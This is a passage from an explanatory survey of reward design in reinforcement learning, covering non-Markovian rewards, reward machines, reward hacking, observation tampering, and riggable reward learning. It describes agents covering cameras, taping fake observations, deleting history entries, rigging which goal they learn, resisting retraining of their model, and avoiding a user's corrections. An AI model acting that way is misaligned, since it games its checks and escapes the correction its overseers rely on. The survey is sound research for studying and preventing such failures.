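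More recently, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the visible reward discovers the exploit by itself. To get ten well-behaved agents, the researchers trained them on the hidden score instead, which requires no memory.

If a lap counts only when the boat has refuelled at a jetty along the way, the reward has to depend on the boat's history unless the state includes a fuel gauge. The same kind of dependence was needed for the robot's coffee.

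### Tasks that no state-based reward captures

Whether a reward captures a goal depends on what the designer requires of it. If the goal is a fixed rule that prescribes one action for each state, a state-based reward can always make that rule optimal, for example by giving 1 for the prescribed action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this test too weak. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

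*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each type includes tasks that no state-based reward can capture. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no state-based reward can make those four better than every other policy.

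A smaller case, adapted from another of their examples, shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it pulls a red or a blue lever. The acceptable policies pull different colours in the two rooms. A state-based reward gives each room its own contribution to the return, so if $V(\text{red}, \text{blue})$ is the return from red in the first room and blue in the second, then

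$$V(\text{red},\text{blue}) + V(\text{blue},\text{red}) = V(\text{red},\text{red}) + V(\text{blue},\text{blue}).$$

If both policies on the left have the highest possible return, both on the right must have it too, so the reward cannot make only the acceptable pair optimal. One bit of memory solves the problem by storing the colour of the last lever, so that the agent can be rewarded when the next one differs. For the grid, a reward machine can store the direction of the first move and reward every later move that matches it.

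The theorem assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and rewards, and a discount factor that is part of the environment. It concerns a policy's expected return from the start, not how easily an agent could learn from the reward. Tasks that no memoryless reward can express are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

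They also give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it works only if the environment is known. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may not find a suitable reward even for a task that looks expressible.

### The axiom that memory can repair

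Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of policies. Suppose a designer can compare any two histories, and any two lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of one history or another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four classical axioms describe coherent preferences of this kind:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them.
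- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four exactly when some utility function $u$ gives each history a number and ranks lotteries by their expected utility. We can then define a history-dependent reward as the change in $u$ at each step, but calculating that change may require a complete memory of the past.

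For a state-based reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step $t$ in front of two histories. The difference in their utilities may shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and that factor may depend on $t$ but not on the histories. They prove that the five axioms hold if and only if

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ in front. This is the usual discounted sum of state-based rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

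The coffee task violates the fifth axiom. Entering the office and staying in the corridor are both worth 0 on their own. If the robot visits the coffee machine first, entering the office is worth 1 and staying in the corridor is still worth 0, and no factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1. If the robot can observe whether it is carrying a cup, entering the office with coffee becomes a different step from entering without it, and the axiom can hold again.

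Risk aversion also needs a reward with memory. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root of the return. The sure return then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if two state-based rewards rank all trajectories identically, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must be a multiple of the other plus a constant. Taking the square root preserves the ranking but does not have this form, so no state-based reward can have a return equal to the square root of another's. The proof considers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. In an environment where most of these are impossible, a suitable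 state-based reward may exist, but it would not carry over to a different environment.

Ignoring discounting, a reward with memory can easily fix this by storing the running total and giving the change in its square root at each step. But the total may take very many values, and a reward machine needs a state for each.

### Work, play and two discount factors

A need for memory can also arise from combining objectives that are each state-based. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives:

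| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves more generally that no state-based method can combine objectives with different discount factors and meet all of the following conditions. Each objective, and the combination, must satisfy the classical axioms and be consistent over time, which means that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's ranking of them. The combination must also be indifferent wherever every objective is indifferent, and every objective must have some influence on it.

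The fix is to store each objective's current weight and multiply it each day by that objective's discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3.00 = 2.70$, while playing one more day and then working is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3.00 = 2.68$, so the agent goes to work.

Unlike the coffee bit, this memory keeps the agent acting on its first-day preferences, which Pitis regards as a problem when preferences change or when later generations have their own. One suggested compromise lets the old weights fade gradually. In an example where the agent slowly comes to value occasional play, a slow fade scores 3.198 out of a possible 3.200 by the first-day preferences, and the agent still eventually adapts to the new ones.

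### Goals about averages and about what could have happened

No reward can express some goals, even if it can read the whole history. Suppose a robot makes two cups of coffee a day for two owners, and the designer wants to maximise the average number of cups that the worse-off owner gets. Giving both cups to the same owner every day scores 0. Tossing a coin each morning to decide who gets both cups scores 1, because each owner gets an average of one cup a day.

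No weighted sum of the owners' cups can reproduce this ranking, because the coin toss would get the average of the two one-sided policies' scores and could not beat both. Skalse and Abate prove that if a state-based reward has to rank all policies correctly, the only combinations of several objectives it can express are weighted sums. A history-dependent reward does not help either, because the coin toss produces a mix of the one-sided policies' days, so any score for whole days also gives it the average of their scores. A history-dependent reward can enforce fairness within each day, by counting each owner's cups and rewarding an even split, but that is a different goal, which the coin toss does not meet.

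Bowling and colleagues find a similar obstacle in constraints on averages, such as maximising earnings while keeping the expected number of accidents below a limit. These can violate the independence and continuity axioms, neither of which concerns memory. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a trajectory to occur with at least 50% probability, without caring how far above 50% it is. Any function of trajectories that favours this trajectory also rewards raising its probability to 100%.

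Subramani and colleagues found that functions of trajectories can express everything that state-based rewards, reward machines and LTL can, but not vice versa. Reward machines and LTL can each express goals that the other cannot. One reason is that a tiny change in a policy can only slightly change its value under a discounted reward machine, while under LTL the value can jump. A robot that goes to the coffee machine with a probability of 1% at each step satisfies "eventually coffee" with certainty, whereas a robot that never goes has no chance. Under a reward of 1 for the first visit, discounted at 0.9, the first robot's value is only about 0.09, and it falls smoothly to 0 as the probability does. A reward machine can rank one delivery below two and two below three, but LTL cannot when each policy leads to a single certain outcome. Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions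 from the current state, and they caution that parts of it change for agents with memory.

Some goals are also about what an agent *could* have done. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can obey this instruction without ever returning, so the record of where it went does not show whether it obeyed. For any known environment, there is an ordinary reward that ranks policies the same way as the task, for instance one that penalises every state with no way back. But someone has to identify those states first, and the list can be wrong in another environment. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward works in all environments, except for tasks that do not really depend on what is possible. LTL does not help, because its formulas describe only what actually happens.

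### Rules about how the agent got there

Safety requirements often concern how a result is achieved. A designer might want to reward the coffee robot for a delivery only if it didn't get that result by blocking the camera that checks the cup. Two runs can end in the same state, with the camera clear and a delivery on record, even though the robot covered the lens for ten seconds in one of them. Unless the state includes some record of the blocking, a reward based only on the final step will be the same for both runs. (A later section discusses an experiment on sensor blocking.)

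The designer could instead penalise every step on which the lens is covered, which needs no memory. But that puts a price on blocking. With a penalty of 0.5 and a payment of 1 for a delivery, one blocked step is a good bargain. It also punishes a robot that wipes the lens for good reasons. A history-dependent reward can withhold the payment itself, for example with the formula

$$\neg\text{blocked}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{delivered},$$

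which requires the lens to stay clear until the delivery.

A designer who can express such rules may still write the wrong one. A natural first attempt might be $\mathbf{G}(\text{delivered} \to \neg\text{blocked})$, "whenever a delivery happens, the lens is clear". The robot can satisfy this by covering the lens, putting a lid on an empty cup and uncovering the lens just before the camera records the delivery. The "until" formula rules that out, but the robot may be able to turn the camera towards the wall, which triggers no *blocked* event. The "until" formula also disqualifies a robot that wiped the lens an hour earlier. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering if the state captured its effects. That condition is hard to meet, because the designer would have to know which effects to record.

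### How wrong can a reward be?

In practice the reward that someone writes down will differ from the one they meant. Recall that Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is safe. When one set of clean rooms gets a higher proxy reward than another, it has at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the other set can at most match its worth by including the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic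 above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic half the time, and nothing else, has a true value of 0.5 and gets 0.5 from the proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy, even though its true value is higher, at 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. This is because return is linear in visit counts. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function gives a direction in which return rises. If two functions have different directions, some small move raises return under one and lowers it under the other. The result also holds among only the policies that are close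 to optimal under the proxy, or only the nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit counts, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way.

The theorem assumes a finite environment and state-based rewards. It also applies to reward machines, because their rewards are state-based once the state includes both the environment's state and the machine's. Memory lets a designer specify more goals exactly, but a slightly wrong specification is still hackable.

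Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does.

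The boat example shows how the two tests differ. Let the true reward be net clockwise progress, and let the reference policy be a clumsy driver who still manages a lap or two, so that points and progress are correlated. Rewarding any checkpoint fails the weaker test, because the optimal policy shuttles and makes no net progress. The reward machine passes, because its optimal policy drives laps. The machine is still hackable under the strict definition, since it gives 6 points for five laps in the wrong direction and only 1 point for shuttling, although driving the wrong way is worse. This matters if training stops early, because an agent that switches from shuttling to driving the wrong way gets more reward but becomes worse at the race.

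## Can an agent falsify the record that its reward is computed from?

A carefully specified reward can still go wrong because it is computed only from a record of the world, such as a camera image, a log or a list of detected events. The agent may be able to change this record without doing the task. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can either clean the floor or cover its camera.

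### The floor and the lens

Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's input. They write the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $S_t$ describes the task-relevant features, such as the dirt on the floor, and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the image depends on them. Cleaning changes $S_t$, while covering the lens changes $\Theta^O_t$ and counts as tampering if it takes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range the designer intended.

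An agent must be allowed some control over what it observes, since a robot has to turn its camera to get around. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, therefore distinguish misleading observations from corrupted ones. A vacuum robot that points its camera at a clean part of the room gets a misleading observation and games its reward without tampering. A surveillance system that short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime has corrupted its observations. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the vacuum robot's lens also counts as tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, because the image no longer depends on the dirt.

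The causal diagram has two paths to the reward:

clean → floor → image → reward

cover → lens → image → reward

The diagram admits a control incentive over the lens under the path test. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the agent sees only four tiles and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can tape fake diamonds to its lens, and they stay in view wherever it goes. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

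An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has less incentive to falsify the record by covering the lens, because it needs the camera to find its way around. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see.

Everitt and Hutter consider falsifying the record harder to prevent than tampering with the reward function, which the next section discusses. One defence against tampering is to have the agent judge imagined futures with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by replacing the function. This doesn't stop the agent from falsifying the record, because if the present function rewards a black image, it also rewards an imagined future that contains one.

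### Three rewards for the same robot

Suppose the robot has ten steps and can see four patches of dirt, each of which takes two steps to clean. Covering the lens takes one step, and pushing a box in front of it takes two. Consider three rules, each of which pays 1 at the end of every step that meets its condition:

- the current image shows no dirt;
- the current image shows no dirt, and the history of actions contains no "cover";
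- the robot is almost certain that the floor is clean.

| Plan | Current image | Full history | Robot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cover the lens | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push a box in front of the lens | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The history rule stops the robot from covering the lens but not from using the box. The history contains the push, but whoever wrote the rule didn't anticipate that the robot might use a box. The belief rule gives the right answer in all three cases, but only under conditions discussed below.

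### Turner's argument against grading what the agent sees

In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019), Alex Turner argues that rewarding single observations is a problem even if nobody can tamper with the reward function. His example is a function that takes a camera image and returns the verdict a wise person would reach after long thought. That person could not say whether a black image is good or bad, because many different situations produce it, and an image of people dying might be real or an expert fake.

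The designer therefore has to choose reward values that make the agent behave well in a particular environment, rather than values that reflect how good each image is. One comment on the post describes an agent that should gather blue blocks and earns reward for seeing blue. This may work if the agent can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. The reward function is the same in both cases, so whether it is safe depends on what the agent can do.

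Turner concludes that there may be no reward based on observations under which most optimal policies behave well. This assumes the agent plans far ahead, can find the optimal policy and sees only part of the world.

Turner thinks the argument also covers rewards that score the last $n$ observations together, unless $n$ is enormous. The cleaning robot example shows why scoring only a few observations together may not prevent cheating. Suppose the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens on the first step, and the reward depends on the last three images. The reward function can withhold reward while those images show all the dirt vanishing at once. But from the third step on, all three images show a clean floor, exactly as they would if an honest robot had finished the job. If the function rewards the honest robot, it must also reward the cheating one, which gets 8 in ten steps,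 while cleaning gets 3.

With a window of $n$ images, a robot that cheats with a photograph loses $n-1$ steps of reward, once. If fresh dirt keeps falling, an honest robot loses a little reward every day, so for any fixed $n$, cheating earns more in a long enough run. The moment of cheating stays in the window only if the window covers the entire run.

The argument doesn't apply when the agent and the reward function can see the full state, because a state-based reward can then make any fixed rule of behaviour optimal. Turner also exempts methods that grade whole trajectories of observations, and expects the problem to ease when observations are very rich. In these cases a suitable reward may exist, but it still has to be found, and a person who grades trajectories may see only part of what happened.

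Turner no longer endorses the post's assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, and now thinks that rewards shape what an agent learns during training. The point about optimal policies does not depend on that assumption, but it may be less relevant to the agents that training produces.

### What the full history adds

Everitt and colleagues show that rewarding an agent based on its full history of actions and observations can remove the incentive to tamper, if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The reward function can then give reward only as long as the agent's history matches that policy. In the diamond gridworld, such a function would reward an agent that goes one step up, then steps to the right, then stops. Taping on a fake diamond would require a different move, after which the agent would get no more reward.

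The researchers call this solution conceptually simple but perhaps impractical. A designer who already knows the right policy could program it directly and would not need reinforcement learning. In practice, the reward function has to recognise a finished job however the agent did it, so it has to interpret the history.

The actions help with this. A run of black images could mean that someone switched off the lights, but if the images follow the action "cover", the explanation is obvious. With the box, the function also has to encode the fact that pushing it forward blocks the view. Everitt and Hutter consider a more elaborate case, in which a very capable agent builds itself a second set of sensors and motors and uses them to control what the original camera records. The history would contain the construction work, but a reward function might not account for its purpose.

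The owner can correct some of these mistakes if the reward function is still learning. If the owner reports that the floor is dirty, the function can learn to stop rewarding black images, and the robot then has to clean or find another trick. Everitt and Hutter say that such feedback greatly reduces the incentive to corrupt observations but does not remove it. How much it helps depends on how quickly the function learns and how easily the robot finds new tricks.

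Altering the history itself is a different problem. In the mathematics, past actions and observations are fixed, but a real robot probably stores them as entries in a file. If the robot can delete the entry for "cover", the reward function receives a history in which the covering never happened, so no rule about covering will help. Like the record of the coffee robot's visit, the file needs its own node in the causal diagram. A history-based reward also cannot penalize an agent that has already replaced the reward function.

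### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world. Many planning agents have a model that predicts future observations. The model's belief state, $B_t$, summarises everything in the history that the model uses to make those predictions. For the cleaning robot, this could be a list of probabilities that each patch is dirty. Covering the lens turns the image black, but the probabilities stay high because the model predicts that the dirt would reappear if the robot removed the cover.

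This works only if the model keeps track of the dirt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages this only if some possible future observation would reveal the dirt. Their gridworld meets this condition because trying to add a fifth fake to the agent's lens clears the lens completely. But if the robot permanently glues its lens shut, no future image depends on the floor, and the model may stop representing the dirt.

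The reward function also has to read the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the function takes the first number as the probability of "clean" and training replaces the first model with the second, the robot starts to earn reward for dirty floors.

This could give the robot a reason to interfere with its own model. If it plans assuming that its future self will act on the new model, it may gain by keeping the old one and so resist further training. Everitt and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if the robot instead plans as though it will always choose actions using its current model. Their result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the agent may be able to reach a belief state to which the reward function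 assigns the wrong reward.

A similar concern came up in the comments on Turner's post, where one reader proposed rewarding an agent for the diamonds in its model of the world. Turner doubted that the model's concept of a diamond would be precise enough for an agent that tries to maximise diamonds. The reader expected such an agent to make a great many diamonds, but granted that it might recognise only those with a typical diamond shape.

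A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can express every task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of beliefs is that the agent has already interpreted the history. Either design can withhold reward until the evidence is clear, which gives the robot a reason to uncover its lens and look. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine which design is easier to build.

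### When the event detectors are wrong

A reward machine gets all its information about the world from the labelling function, and a labelling mistake can have lasting effects. One false *coffee* label moves the machine from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee", where it stays until the run ends. A reward computed only from the current image would be correct again as soon as the image was.

Labels can be wrong by chance or because the agent made them wrong, and testing for one kind of error is little help in predicting the other. Suppose a robot's detector wrongly reports *clean* on 1% of steps. If the errors are random, the rate stays at 1% however long the robot trains. But if glare from a window always causes this error, a robot rewarded for that label can learn to sit by the window, where nearly all its *clean* labels will be false.

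Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested how random label errors affect trained agents. They trained ten agents in each of two small worlds, with correct reward machines and perfect labels, until every agent always succeeded. Then they corrupted a fixed share of the labels at random and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button, then finds and eats a cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In SymbolWorld, it sees an instruction at the start and has to reach the matching symbol.

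| Labels corrupted | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

SymbolWorld looks much safer, but every failure there came from an agent that reached the wrong symbol. If an error affects the label that carries the instruction, the agent pursues the wrong goal even if all later labels are correct. Random errors rarely affect that label, but an adversary might target it. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) studies outside attackers who interfere with labels to make trained agents fail. Neither study gave the agent a reason to corrupt its own labels.

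Li and colleagues trained agents that had to act without seeing the true labels. Each agent had an imperfect model to help it estimate the state of its reward machine, and the researchers compared three ways of using such a model:

- Take the most likely label at each step and treat it as certain.
- Keep a probability for each machine state, and treat every label as independent new evidence.
- Predict the machine state directly from the whole history, with a model that can learn which errors go together.

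An agent that treated its guesses as certain drove recklessly. In one task, it had to fetch a package from beyond a traffic light, with only a forward-facing camera. It often reversed through the junction, which kept the light out of view. Because the light was red less than half the time, the agent's best guess was always that it had not run a red light.

Treating every label as new evidence led to a different mistake, which was counting the same chance more than once. In a kitchen task, each chore had a one-third chance of being done already, and the agent could check only by going in. Outside the door, it counted that chance again at every step, so after $t$ steps it estimated a $1 - (2/3)^t$ probability that a given chore was done. After ten steps the estimate was 98%, and the agent often never entered the kitchen. The same method made a mining robot dig repeatedly in a spot with a 30%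 chance of containing gold. Its estimate that it had found gold rose to 51% after the second dig, although digging there again could not help.

The method that used the whole history avoided these mistakes and performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels, but training its model required the true machine states.

The rewards in training came from the true events, so a false label earned the reversing car and the idle cleaner nothing, even though they look like agents that avoid evidence to protect their reward. Accurate information was useful, and in a fourth task some agents seem to have sought it out. That task required them to touch a pillar of a particular colour, and the labels were least certain at the edge of touching range. Li and colleagues believe that agents with the cruder methods still succeeded because they learned to drive closer.

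In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the reward depends on noisy labels. The agent keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. Its reward at each step is the increase in the probability that the machine has accepted the run, minus the increase in the probability that the machine has rejected it. This is a belief-based reward, although a fixed formula calculates the belief. With labels that were 80% reliable, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. When all the relevant detectors in the coffee task were noisy, a learned reward machine outperformed the correct handwritten one. Small chances of a false success added up over the run and, with the handwritten machine, could end it too early.

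The formula also treats repeated labels as independent evidence. In the paper's example, a coffee detector is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so a detection means a 65% chance that the robot has found one. If the robot stays where it is and the detector fires twice more, the calculated probability rises to 88% and then 96%, although the robot has learned nothing new.

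Under this reward, such overconfidence can increase the robot's reward. If the office detector is perfect, a robot that leaves after one detection earns about 0.65 when it reaches the office, while a robot that waits for two more earns about 0.96. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, waiting is clearly worthwhile. The paper acknowledges the overconfidence but reports that it had little practical effect in the experiments. The detectors in the main experiments had fixed error rates, so agents could choose where to stand and how long to wait but could not make a detector less accurate.

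## What happens when the agent's history decides which reward function it is given?

An agent that covers a lens falsifies the record of what happened but doesn't change its reward function. Many systems, however, learn their reward function from people, because handwritten ones often turn out to be wrong. If such a system acts while it is still learning, its actions can affect what people tell it, and therefore which reward function it ends up with.

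### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it during the same run. They describe a learning process as a rule that takes the complete history $h$ and gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability, $P(R \mid h)$. The value of a policy is the average, over the histories it may produce, of

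$$\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h).$$

The history appears twice in this formula. It determines how much reward each candidate reward function gives and how much weight that function receives. An agent can therefore raise its expected reward by doing a task better or by shifting weight to a reward function with an easier task.

In one example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. The child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine, because banking is easier to succeed at. Whether the child can influence which goal it adopts depends on what it already knows about its parents.

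Suppose the parents always agree, but the child does not know what they will say. Asking either parent then reveals something that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process **uninfluenceable**. The reward function depends on which possible world $\mu$ the agent is in, and the history only provides evidence about that:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

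Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process **riggable**.

A process is **unriggable** if, at every point in a run, the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does next. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. For example, if each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the child has a 50% chance of either career whomever it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable because, in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks, and no fact about the world determines it.

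Designers can create a riggable process by accident. Armstrong and colleagues mention a program that asks the user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user types it correctly, so the program gains by telling the user the password.

The sum above is a single history-dependent reward, so one could express the whole learning process as one function. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from that function whether the process was riggable.

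### Losing under every goal, and reversing the goal

Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. Under the banking reward function, asking the father scores 10 and asking the mother scores 9. Under the medicine reward function, the scores are 1 and 0. But a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and gets 9, while a child who asks the father becomes a doctor and gets 1. A reward-maximising child therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father scores higher under either reward function.

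Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never does this when the process is unriggable. For every riggable process, there is a consistent way to swap the candidate reward functions for others that makes an optimal agent do it.

Unriggable learning has a different problem, which a chess example illustrates. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

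The stricter definition does not fully remove this problem. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. For the parents who toss coins, the construction assigns the world where both say "banker" a reward of 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical one. Nobody would design that on purpose, but it shows that the facts that determine the reward must be the right ones as well as outside the agent's control.

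### Asking, refusing to ask and asking the nearer parent

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened otherwise. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't change which reward function it is given.

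Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea in a small gridworld. The money is one step north of the agent, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gets the average of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have heard if it had walked straight to its mother, and the researchers treat that answer as the correct goal. They trained both agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set-up.

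| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent learns to do | Its nominal return | Its true return | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
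| Both agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to its mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, because it gets the full reward for banking only if its history contains her answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

In the second case, asking would change the agent's goal to medicine, which is worth at most 1. The standard agent therefore doesn't ask. It keeps half of the banking reward and nominally earns $10/2 - 0.1 = 4.9$, but under the correct goal it earns $-0.1$, the penalty for taking one step.

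In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3. When they agree, it earns 5.2 on average, so its true average is 2.45.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers score both agents by the answer it was built to follow. If the father were right, following the mother would be a mistake. The design prevents the agent from choosing its adviser, so someone else has to make that choice.

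Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle much of the process in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Rocks, diamonds and the user in the way

Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can also edit its goal directly. In their gridworld, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two numbers stored on tiles determine what each is worth. The agent can switch either number between −1 and 1 by stepping on its tile. At first the numbers reward rocks, but the user wants diamonds and corrects both numbers when the agent passes. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything.

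Changing the numbers is tampering with the reward function. Walking around the user to avoid correction tampers with the feedback that updates it.

One remedy is the defence from the previous section, in which the agent judges imagined futures by its present reward function. At step $k$, it maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. What the agent does about correction depends on whether it plans for its own later change of goal:

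- An agent that considers the change foresees that, once corrected, it would stop gathering rocks. By its present goal that is a loss, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that ignores the change plans as if its present goal will guide all its later actions. It sets out for the rocks, passes the user, gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) called these agents "realistic" and "ignorant". The ignorant agent is easier to correct, but it can waste effort, for example by filling the goal area with rocks and later clearing them out. It also does nothing to protect its goal from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions it will actually take, may consider them.

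*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical method for an agent to judge changes to itself by its present values. When the reward for a new experience differs from the agent's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the agent's present estimates of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

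In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch. The protected learner did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, here and in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, but it needed initial data free of hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected these data in versions without the exploit, so the agent started out preferring diamonds. By contrast, Everitt and colleagues' agent starts with the wrong preference and needs the user to change it. A filter that rejects whatever its current estimates score lower could also reject that correction. The experiments are good evidence that the method protects a goal that is already right, but they did not test whether it lets people correct a wrong one.

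### Learning what the user wants

The other remedies in Everitt and colleagues let an agent plan for correction without resisting it. In direct learning, the agent maximises the user's intended reward function and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. If the agent knows the user's corrections are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible. It has no incentive to falsify the feedback, because false feedback would not change what the user wants.

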